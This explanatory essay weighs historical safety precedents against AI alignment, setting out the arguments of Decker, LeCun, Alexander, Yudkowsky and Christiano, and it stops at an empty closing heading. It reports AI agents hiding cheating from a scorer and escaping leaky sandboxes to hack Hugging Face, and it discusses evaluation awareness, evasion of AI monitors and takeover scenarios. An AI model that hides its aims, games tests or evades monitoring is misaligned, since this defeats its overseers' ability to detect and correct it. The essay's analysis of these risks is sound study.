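# Does safety engineering keep pace with powerful technologies? What aviation, nuclear power, cars and computer security suggest about AI alignment

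## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence system reliably do what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with doing something else. Researchers are still working on this task while AI companies build more capable systems. The danger depends on how much progress researchers have made by the time a misaligned system could do irreparable damage. No such damage is on record, so people often argue about the danger by comparing AI with older technologies. Those who expect alignment to be ready in time tend to cite aircraft and cars, which became far safer through decades of use, while those who doubt it cite computer security, nuclear accidents and lost space probes.

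### What counts as aligned

An AI system can do something its designers did not want without being misaligned. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it had the right objective but pursued it badly. Misaligned behaviour comes from a problem with the objective, and it can be highly competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits that the line is hard to draw in places, but the distinction makes comparison with older machines awkward, because a cracked engine part is always a breakdown and never the competent pursuit of a wrong objective.

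Carlsmith also distinguishes two standards of alignment. A system is "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would cause misaligned behaviour, and "practically aligned" if no input it will actually receive would do so. The practical standard is easier to meet, since developers can limit what a system has access to or restrict it to narrow tasks, but it holds only as long as someone controls those circumstances. It is still the standard that matters for forecasting catastrophe, because a system does harm in the situations it actually encounters.

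Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The essay *The Problem* defines it somewhat more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including military ones. *A Cursed Problem*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines aligning such a system as getting useful work out of it reliably and without a catastrophe. But danger could start well short of superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument requires only systems that can make plans, understand their own situation, and beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy.

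### Three chances multiplied

An estimate of AI catastrophe can take the form of a simple product:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(inadequate, given built) × P(catastrophe, given built and inadequate)

In words, this is the chance that somebody builds dangerously capable systems, times the chance that alignment is still inadequate when they do, times the chance that this leads to catastrophe. Carlsmith condenses a longer argument into nearly this form. The three events need not be independent, because each chance takes the earlier events as given. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar formula and adds a term for disasters outside its chain of events, without which the product is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe.

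Carlsmith warns that people using this method may treat the steps as less connected than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Splitting an argument into many steps also tends to lower the final figure, while combining them into a few can hide steps that all have to go wrong.

Alignment research enters mainly through the middle factor, where the date dangerous systems arrive matters as much as the research. The same body of knowledge might be enough if they arrive in twenty years but far too little if they arrive in two. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models this. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard of every later system (the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control) shrinks in proportion to e^(−S), so adding ln 2 to the stock halves the hazard at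 a given capability and pace of development. The model also needs a figure for how much protection a month of research provides, which Gan says nobody has measured.

People with very different expectations accept this dependence on timing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He expects that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the field is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The two disagree about the size of the middle factor and how fast it shrinks.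 Amodei also argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people build AI, so they are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Any estimate of that factor is therefore partly a forecast of what companies and governments will do.

Some optimists would drop the middle factor almost entirely. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that alignment research is capabilities research, and that an aligned AI is simply a capable one. If that were right, alignment could hardly lag behind capability. Carlsmith starts from the opposite presumption, that it is generally harder to build something that performs a function and meets a standard of safety than something that only performs the function. A secure email program, for example, is harder to write than an email program. This presumption seems sound for technology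 in general, but it only establishes that safety takes extra work. People turn to history to judge whether that work will be finished when the systems arrive.

### Why forecasters look to other technologies

To predict when a tunnel will open, a builder can add up the expected time for each stage or look up how late the last thirty tunnels were. Those thirty tunnels are a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. Forecasters like using reference classes because they correct for things a detailed plan doesn't account for, including the planner's optimism.

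Both reasons apply to AI. Direct study of the problem still leaves a very wide range of answers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and recommends that a government-scale project forecast whether it is on track to solve alignment before smarter-than-human systems arrive. Detailed stories about the future also have a poor record. Carlsmith, who set out one such story at length, admits to a background sense that visions of this type generally turn out wrong, and to talking mostly with people who already share the concern.

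AI has no agreed reference class comparable to the thirty tunnels. Decker uses aviation safety, where engineers fix one fault after another without a general theory of why planes crash. Mykel Kochenderfer, a professor of aeronautics who works on safety algorithms, also draws on aviation. In a 2025 Stanford article, he holds up a model of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft and then one of an airliner from only a few decades later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of efforts to build superintelligence, prefers comparisons with space probes, the Chernobyl reactor and France's defences in 1940. Carlsmith thinks AI is more like an engineered virus in a laboratory freezer than a plane or a rocket. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a blog post replying to Decker, places AI somewhere between airplanes and people.

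Each choice of precedent nearly settles the answer in advance. A forecaster who compares AI to aircraft will expect steady improvement, while one who compares it to space probes will expect a loss on an early attempt. So a precedent is useful only with an explanation of why it turned out as it did. If planes became safe because investigators could recover and study the wreckage, then the comparison with AI depends on whether an AI failure would leave evidence to study and people alive to study it.

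### Two meanings of "safety kept pace"

The claim that safety kept pace with a technology can mean two things. Eventual safety means that the technology's failure rate falls to a level society accepts, however many disasters came first. Safety in time means that safety work is good enough before the first irreversible failure. Aviation achieved eventual safety but not safety in time, because engineers made flying very safe only after people had died in crashes.

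Aviation survived those crashes because they were not irrecoverable for the technology as a whole. An irrecoverable failure is one after which nobody can correct the mistake and try again. After a plane crash the passengers cannot do this, but investigators, manufacturers and every other airline can. The same failure can therefore be irrecoverable for one group and recoverable for a larger one. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, makes this point about Mars Observer, a NASA probe that fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The scientists who had staked years on the mission had no second try, but humanity did.

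Whether a failure is irrecoverable is also separate from how large or sudden it is. Carlsmith treats AI failures that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage as one step in his argument and the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a further step, because people might contain the damage and change course. A loss of control could be gradual and still be permanent. Avoiding such a failure once is not enough. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* frames the requirement stage by stage, with developers needing enough time at each stage to make sure that the next generation of systems will not destroy humanity.

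Only safety in time is relevant to the product of three chances, because the second chance concerns the state of alignment at a particular date. A technology's safety record fifty years after its invention is weak evidence about that. Long safety records also involve a selection effect, since a technology can have one only if people survived its early failures.

### Harm per use and total harm

A claim of eventual safety can rest on either of two measures. One is harm per unit of use, such as deaths per flight or per kilometre. The other is total harm, the rate multiplied by the amount of use, which rises whenever use grows faster than the rate falls. American roads illustrate the difference well because the figures go back to 1900, when the country had about 8,000 registered vehicles. The table's early rows come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities,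 1900–2023* (2025). The 1994 figures come from a historical table by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the 2023 figures come from its *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025).

| Year | Road deaths, US | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 36 | 36.00 |
| 1904 | 172 | 22.93 |
| 1907 | 581 | 40.35 |
| 1994 | 40,716 | 1.73 |
| 2023 | 40,901 | 1.26 |

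Between 1900 and 1904, American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than a third, but total deaths rose almost fivefold because people were driving seven and a half times as far. The rate did not improve steadily, and by 1907 it was higher than in 1900. From 1900 to 2023 it fell nearly thirtyfold, while the yearly number of deaths grew more than a thousandfold. From 1994 to 2023 the rate dropped by about a quarter and the number of deaths hardly changed. Someone could read these figures correctly and call the record either a triumph of safety engineering or a continuing disaster.

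For AI, the gap between the two measures could be wide because copies are cheap to run. According to Astral Codex Ten, tens of thousands of copies of a model worked at once in one OpenAI test in the summer of 2026. If a model misbehaves in one task out of a million, that rate may reassure a single user, but someone responsible for a billion tasks would expect about a thousand cases.

If a failure is irrecoverable, the relevant measure is the chance that it happens even once. In Gan's calculation, a steady hazard adds up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of one per cent a month gives about 11 per cent over a year. Some danger accrues with each month that a system of a given capability is in use, and some with each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower development adds months of exposure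 without reducing the danger of each step, unless researchers use those months to lower the hazard itself.

### Where the two camps part

Most of the disagreement over precedents concerns five questions about how a technology becomes safe. One is whether developers can learn from failures. Decker expects them to find and fix faults in real systems, as aviation engineers do. Yudkowsky replies that the lessons must come from systems too weak to kill everyone and still hold for systems strong enough to do so. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter accepts that there is a first critical attempt and sees the remaining dispute as quantitative, about how much of what researchers learn from earlier AI will still apply.

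If waiting for accidents is too harmful, can analysis replace experience? Engineers make bridges and rockets reliable partly by understanding the physics and designing each part to suit it. According to Carlsmith, AI developers mostly search for a system that performs well and then experiment to learn its properties. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) recounts how airlines moved from reacting to crashes towards predicting them by analysing data from ordinary flights. This is an intermediate case, because the analysis depends on a great deal of experience.

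A further question is whether makers adopt known fixes when these cost money or time. Amodei describes commercial incentives that can drive companies into a race to the bottom, and hopes that competition for staff and customers can raise standards instead. Carlsmith is concerned that a company that spends money or time on caution will fall behind one that does not.

A failure is adversarial if an intelligent agent looks for a way to cause it and then does so. Burglary is adversarial because a burglar searches for weaknesses that others missed, while metal fatigue involves no such search. A misaligned AI system with a reason to pass its safety tests might also look for gaps in them. Carlsmith thinks computer security may be the closest analogue among familiar fields.

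The last question is how much time there is. Aviation had decades to improve. Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A safety method that works well over forty years may be of little use if there are only four years to apply it.

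## The case that safety improves through use

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker argues against AI 2040, a plan to pause development once AI is very capable, use that AI for alignment research and only then go further. He doubts that such a pause would achieve much. His reasons make a fairly complete case that safety comes from building and using a technology, but they don't all depend on each other, and some are much stronger than others.

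### Decker's premises

Decker argues that when metal fatigue in an engine brings down a plane, regulators mandate engine inspections, and planes stop crashing for that reason. The causes of crashes are separate enough for engineers to remove them one at a time, and he expects AI faults to be similar. Most of his case depends on this premise, which is about the faults more than the people fixing them. If many AI failures came from one source, such as a goal the developers never intended, patching the failures one at a time would leave the source in place.

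Decker points out that engineers do more than learn from crashes. They also test planes in advance, build in redundancy so that one broken part does not bring down the aircraft, and watch for deviations that could become a threat. By his argument, AI could become safer without disasters happening first, as long as tests catch the faults that matter. Such tests are harder to arrange for a machine that can detect when it is being tested.

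He also thinks safety work cannot get far ahead of the technology. He argues that nobody is working out how to keep flying saucers from crashing, and that if someone invents one, engineers will test it and patch it like anything else. His example is LessWrong, a web forum where people were discussing the dangers of AI in the 2000s. By his account, they identified the basic problem, an AI doing things people don't want, but they pictured the AI as a discrete program that somebody writes and did not foresee machine learning, in which developers train a system instead of writing out its behaviour.

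This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Decker draws. As a commenter under his essay points out, AI 2040 would slow development when researchers already had very capable systems to study, trained with the same techniques they would later use for superintelligence. Decker's objection works against pure theory, but under this plan researchers would experiment on real systems. The commenter adds that current systems show signs of deception and of evaluation awareness (an AI recognising or suspecting that it is being tested), and that people predicted both before they knew what AI would look like. If so, the early theorists correctly predicted some of AI's failures, even though they were wrong about what kind of system it would be.

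Decker's boldest premise is that alignment and capability are the same thing. He argues that developers train AI to accomplish the goals they set, that telling it to write some code is not categorically different from telling it not to kill everyone, and that the same techniques teach both. His view has some support, since the training that made chatbots polite and less likely to help with crimes also made them far better at following instructions. But a model that starts giving honest answers in training may have come to value honesty, or it may have learned what its trainers want to see. The commenter objects that a capable system could do either, and that nobody can yet tell which has happened.

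Decker would rely on AI systems to monitor each other. People write software without reading machine code, he argues, so they need not understand the inner workings of an AI either. He compares the arrangement to a dictatorship that ought to be very stable because it can see its citizens' inner motivations and desires. The comparison assumes that the monitors can see the motives of other AI systems, which researchers are still trying to make possible. The monitors may also be less capable than the systems they watch.

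Even if all this works, Decker is still worried about AI. He thinks that if it destroys or enslaves humanity, it will be because other humans directed it to.

### Turbojets that nobody had built yet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has been using cars and aircraft to answer fears about AI for a decade. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post that LeCun had labelled as not really serious. He wrote that robots taking over the world would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

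By 2023 LeCun had switched his analogy to aircraft. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. He expanded on this in an interview that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, saying that people like Yudkowsky imagine developers switching on a superintelligent system and losing control because they got something slightly wrong. He compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people in it and hope. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise and took decades of fine tuning.

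TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, acknowledges such deaths but still thinks the method has a good record. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many had to have hands amputated. Companies sold drugs without testing them. In each case people found and dealt with the root causes of disasters, which Crawford calls a reliable path to safety except that people had to die first. He adds that during the twentieth century the public came to demand more care in advance, so self-driving cars have gone through far more safety testing than the first cars did. A new technology therefore need not repeat aviation's early decades, which helps the optimists' case, but only to the extent that AI companies take such care.

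LeCun's argument relies on that care more than Decker's does. Decker trusts a method of finding and fixing faults, while LeCun trusts engineers not to release a dangerous design. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said, according to Fortune. He also had in mind a design in which developers would hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and easier than others had claimed.

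With the turbojet comparison, LeCun was therefore making a promise about a machine that did not exist, and he did not extend it to the chatbots of the day. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, he agreed with many safety researchers that language models were uncontrollable, but thought them too weak to be a threat. That position is much less comforting now that companies have kept making language models stronger.

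LeCun's recent statements are more confident. In October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building a jet if proper safety standards are in place (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that a superhuman system will not suddenly appear and rule humanity because AI improves gradually across many fields. He also said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Software development is a large exception, because people use software to build AI systems and to break into computers.

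LeCun was also unmoved when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called it "totally preventable" and said the sandboxes meant to contain the agents were leaky and badly designed. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who considers superintelligence science fiction, likewise blames bad engineering. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

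LeCun and Jordan may well be right about the sandboxes. But LeCun also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and Jordan says many of the young people at these companies aren't really engineers. If the people building AI don't work like jet designers or chemical engineers, the safety record of those professions is weak evidence about how safe their systems will be. The claim that engineers just don't build unsafe things is a prediction about how particular companies will behave, and one of the leading companies ran an experiment that both men think it should have contained.

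### Why makers might pay for safety

Optimists can argue that customers will pay for this engineering. On Decker's view of alignment, an AI that ignores its instructions is a worse product, and its maker loses money by selling it.

Suppose a business gains $100 when an AI agent completes a task and spends $400 cleaning up when the agent botches it. A failure leaves the business $500 worse off than a success, so cutting the failure rate from two per cent to one is worth $5 per task, and the agent's maker could charge up to that much more for the improvement. This incentive to reduce failures grows as customers hand over bigger jobs. Nobody would let an AI run a factory if it went wrong as often as an early chatbot, so companies that want the factory's business have to make their AI more reliable first.

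The argument is sound for failures that customers notice and pay for. But if each botched task also does $10,000 of damage to strangers, the improvement is worth $105 per task to everyone together and still only $5 to the buyer. Buyers also pay nothing extra to avoid failures that look like successes, such as a program that passes its tests by cheating. Liability law or compulsory insurance can make the maker pay for the strangers' losses, but only if those losses are small enough for somebody to cover, which rules out human extinction.

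Decker does not rely on customers alone. He thinks that a company with market power can delay a model to fix problems, and that the present leaders are at least reasonably concerned with safety. He argues that slowing them down would let others catch up and encourage everyone to take bigger risks, so he would rather have a monopoly. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he writes that companies can reduce the danger through costly steps, such as spending more on monitoring or delaying when a risky situation comes up, and that these steps "will likely be ideologically motivated". The company Mechanize sponsored that post, though Decker says this had no influence on his views.

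This gives up much of the economic argument. If every safety measure made the product more valuable, a company would adopt it for profit, whatever its ideology and whether or not it led its rivals. In Decker's later account, customers pay for ordinary reliability, but protection against the worst outcomes depends on what the leading companies' managers happen to believe.

### Would it work on a person?

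Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Decker with a story. Decker falls into Hell, where demons make him do their clerical work. They are far stronger than he is but need hours for what he does in a minute. They beat him when he makes mistakes and beat him harder when he tries to escape, and eventually he stops doing either. Encouraged by this, about ten thousand demons plan to make some ten million copies of him and his friends, give them superhuman strength and let them into the realm that supplies most of the demons' power.

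Decker asks the demons how they plan to keep control. One says beatings have solved every problem so far and will solve new ones as they come up. Another dislikes armchair theorising and thinks nobody can learn to control stronger slaves without having some, though he suggests making a few of the copies overseers. A third trusts insurance because traders who train their slaves badly will pay higher premiums. When Decker asks whether he might obey only as long as they can punish him, the demon beats him for the thought and considers the matter settled.

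The joke contains an argument about evidence. A slave who has accepted his masters and a slave who is waiting for his chance behave alike while the masters are stronger. Watching good behaviour changes the odds between the two possibilities by a ratio:

odds of waiting, after = odds of waiting, before × P(good behaviour if waiting) / P(good behaviour if loyal)

If both slaves behave well nearly all the time, the ratio is close to one, and the demons learn almost nothing from months of good behaviour. The insurers have the same problem, because every claim they have seen comes from a period when the traders could still punish the slaves. Metal fatigue in an engine part doesn't depend on whether anyone is inspecting it, so engineers learn something about later flights from each inspection.

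The ratio stays near one only if the slave is patient and good at hiding. Clumsy schemers give themselves away, and developers do catch AI systems cheating. Decker's method probably has its best chance here, because systems too weak to hide their aims may reveal them while people can still change the training.

Alexander's story also assumes a motive that exists before training. The man in Hell wanted his freedom before the first beating, whereas an AI gets whatever motives it has from its training. LeCun made a related objection in the TIME interview, saying that the desire to dominate comes from being a social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are smart but have no such desire. So Alexander needs a reason to think that training itself can produce aims that survive correction.

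He compares AI training to punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child may come to dislike theft, fear cookies, or take more care not to get caught, and nobody knows in detail which of these outcomes AI training resembles. Developers reward success on tests, some of them impossible to pass honestly, and penalise the cheating they detect, so the obvious lesson is to cheat without getting caught. Alexander notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident discussed how to hide their cheating from the scorer, although at least one of the models involved had certainly had alignment training. None of this requires a wish to dominate. A commenter under Decker's essay appeals to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as resources and protection from interference.

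Alexander does not predict a revolt in his reply. He says the full scenario would require AI that works on longer tasks, is more capable and better understands that humans could stop it, and he considers none of these unlikely. He concedes in a footnote that a small but growing body of research finds that cheating learned on automatically graded tasks does not immediately spread to other kinds of work. He accepts that deep values are possible, because some people stay honest even when it hurts them, but he complains that developers make no serious attempt to produce such values in current training.

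Another commenter thinks Decker and his critics both extrapolate from current AI but disagree about whether it is aligned. Decker believes it is and expects future AI to be the same but smarter, while his critics believe it is not and expect future AI to be misaligned as well. On this view, the disagreement depends on whether today's systems reliably avoid things they know their users would not want, even when the literal instruction permits them.

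Decker answered Alexander in a post called *Am I in Hell*. In a later summary of his position, he describes the likely threat as an AI that behaves like a cancer and evades the AI systems monitoring it for long enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons or by convincing governments that they are under nuclear attack. He accepts that an AI might have destructive aims and hide them, but disputes that it would succeed. It would have to hide its plan from other AI systems for a long time, and it could not outlive the catastrophe, because there are nowhere near enough robots to keep its hardware going. He also rules out a sudden leap in ability, since each new model has taken far more computing power than the last. He sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years.

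Three years is a short guarantee for an argument that began with aviation, and the guarantee depends on the monitors. Yet Decker says in the same post that nobody will ever know whether alignment has succeeded. He argues that people cannot prove that an AI is not scheming, or that the AI systems watching it are not scheming too. Their only evidence will be that they are still alive each day. He sees this as a reason not to pause, because a pause would have no natural end. He compares the situation to the philosopher W.V.O. Quine's example of a visitor who hears islanders say "gavagai" when they see a rabbit. The visitor can never prove that the word means "rabbit", but he and the islanders still manage to communicate.

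People manage to translate unfamiliar words because mistakes in translation do little harm. A visitor who has misunderstood a word will eventually use it wrongly, and someone will correct him. An AI waiting for a chance to cause harm would, like a safe one, operate for a long time without incident, and the first clear sign that people had misjudged it might come when nobody is able to correct it.

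## The case that advanced AI allows no second attempt

Yudkowsky has argued for years that such a sign would come too late. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published in May 2026, he writes that humanity gets one real attempt at superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to make another. He complains that people in AI keep mistaking this for other claims, such as that AI would win instantly or that experiments on weaker systems teach nothing. His examples are two lost spacecraft and a lost war, all cases in which competent people had prepared for trouble.

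### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA launched the Viking 1 lander in 1975, and it worked on the surface of Mars for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Nobody could go and fix it, but its designers had foreseen such problems and built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that might have undone the mistake. NASA never regained contact.

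In Yudkowsky's view, the radio link helped compensate for engineers' inability to reach Viking and repair it, but did not remove that problem, just as an aircraft's wings hold up its weight without removing it. He would say the same of any plan to correct a superintelligence after switching it on, including the popular idea of having several AI systems police one another. If a failure disables the plan itself, nobody has another way to intervene. Viking is a poor example of a failed first attempt, though, because the lander had already worked for six years when NASA lost it.

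Mars Observer failed before it reached Mars. NASA approved the mission in 1984, launched the probe in 1992 and spent $813 million on it. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but neither reproduces eleven months in space.

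Yudkowsky emphasises that NASA had experience from earlier probes, exact knowledge of the relevant physics, fairly simple machinery and years to plan this one mission. He thinks the probe nearly worked because of these advantages. He compares today's AI developers to alchemists, who also had many observations and plenty of recipes that worked, but did not know why they worked.

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have held in the First World War. The line did not cover the Ardennes forest, where French commanders expected an invading army to need at least three days and probably a week, which would give their own troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away, and France fell. Experience had done some harm, because it made the French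 generals confident in beliefs about war that were no longer true.

He also uses the war to answer people who say that AI will offer many chances to learn. France could keep fighting after it lost skirmishes, but losing the war left it no second attempt. Although the invasion was gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another, France had no time to rebuild its defences.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay describes all three cases as failures of control. Viking's engineers lost the means to make corrections, Mars Observer's engineers never saw the fault building up, and the French reacted too slowly. An AI working against its developers could cause all three problems at once.

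### Tests that people can survive

Yudkowsky writes that a theory of how to survive a dangerous AI can come only from experiments that do not kill everyone when they fail. Researchers therefore have to test systems that could not defeat humanity, and what they learn must then hold for systems that could. Better tests cannot remove this gap between the two kinds of system, because people might not survive a test of the more dangerous kind.

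The gap is especially dangerous if the system can tell which side it is on, which was the problem with the demons in Alexander's story. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a political analogy. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, which they could not do once he had an army.

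Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over. According to the supplement, this only tests systems dumb enough to fall for the trick, and being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers could also study the AI's internal workings and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable or build successors, and nobody could have tested the theory beforehand on an AI that had a real opportunity to take over.

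Evaluators already face some of this difficulty. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, says that models are cheating more and learning to recognise when they are being evaluated, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Evaluators then have to work out how such a model would behave outside the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, compares testing advanced AI to testing a space capsule whose software contains a hidden variable. The variable is always 1 in tests and 0 when astronauts are aboard, much of the program depends on it, and nobody can read the code. Ordinary rockets are far easier to test because they don't check whether they are being tested.

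Kokotajlo adds that an AI could pass its tests honestly and change afterwards. Once it was running a research programme alongside vast numbers of copies of itself, it would encounter arguments and discoveries that no test had included, and it might change its mind about obeying.

### Three difficulties at once

The book makes the same argument with more precedents. Its tenth chapter draws on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, according to Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). Faults in space probes often show only after launch. Reactions in a nuclear reactor, such as the one at Chernobyl, can escalate faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. In computer security, defences have to hold against every unusual case that an intelligent attacker might exploit. With superintelligence, the attacker could be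 the system that the defences are meant to contain.

These difficulties are worse in combination than any one alone. The makers of a hostile superintelligence would face an opponent and could not count on making repairs later. A space probe does not work against its engineers, and security engineers can usually repair a hole after someone has exploited it.

But a list of difficulties doesn't show how likely failure is, and Kraus objects that historical analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. He points out that nuclear weapons evolved from explosives that were already lethal, while AI has so far evolved mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. He wrote this in December 2025, and the contrast became harder to draw the following July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

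Kraus is more persuasive about what happens before superintelligence. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. By July 2026, outside evaluators were testing new models before release. Axios reported that they were badly short of time and access, but real developers were still less careless than the story's developers.

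Yudkowsky is also pessimistic because he thinks careful engineers would turn the project down. He compares it to asking an aerospace engineer for a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, he writes, because science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. NASA's procedures can help make a theoretically sound design work in practice, but they cannot supply the design. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand the inner workings of language models, so he expects a serious safety process applied to superintelligence to end with a decision not to build it.

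In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He gives an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks used a function called a sigmoid, which passes training signals back through many layers very poorly. Researchers eventually discovered that a much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far better. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have similarly simple, robust solutions, but he thinks people will make their first critical attempt before finding them.

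### What his critics accept

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to that list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two. He expects ordinary research and development to provide a lot of feedback, since researchers can already study toy versions of alignment failures and set standards, not yet met, for understanding AI systems.

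He also sees no reason for a sudden leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

Christiano is much less hopeful about institutions. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. Decker holds nearly the opposite view, that a misaligned AI is simply a worse product. The feedback Christiano describes is available to researchers who look for it, but nothing forces everyone to look, as crashes did in aviation.

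Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, argued in 2022 that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods. In a comment under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, he wrote that each level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can substantially lower that probability. In his view, how much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones.

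Early deception is useful evidence only if researchers respond to it well. Penalising an AI's clumsy attempts could teach it either to stop deceiving or to deceive more skilfully, just as a child punished for stealing cookies may learn not to steal or only how to avoid getting caught.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith questions what the phrase means. He says anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if it held a deadly poison, they would die before they could learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. The fact that an error would be fatal doesn't show how likely it is. He thinks the worry about AI comes mainly from a separate claim that people cannot learn enough from similar but less dangerous settings.

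Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. It would come when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. He thinks people should aim to prevent any single system from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it.

But they may need other AI systems to do so. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and these systems could together defeat humanity if they could coordinate. Even without coordinating, many systems could seek power at about the same time, such as during a war that gave each an opening. If their attempts came months apart, people would have more chance to deal with one before the next. Carlsmith thinks some of these situations are hard to avoid if development continues, so even if power is spread among many systems, people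 may still face a critical try in a different form.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that calling an extinction risk "one-shot" adds nothing, because extinction is always irreversible. Another replied with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If there is time for several deflection missions, people can learn from a failed one and try again, but if they rely on a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid arrives. By this definition, a try is critical if making it tends to rule out further tries, and launching a superintelligence would qualify because the system could stop anyone from launching another.

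Yudkowsky denies ever having said that people must solve alignment by pure theory, and he agrees that earlier systems teach something. The remaining dispute is whether they teach enough. A commenter who defends him compares this to an artist asking whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that the same point applies to Yudkowsky, whose essay gives no way to measure how much learning will transfer to AI that could take over.

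### How much learning carries over

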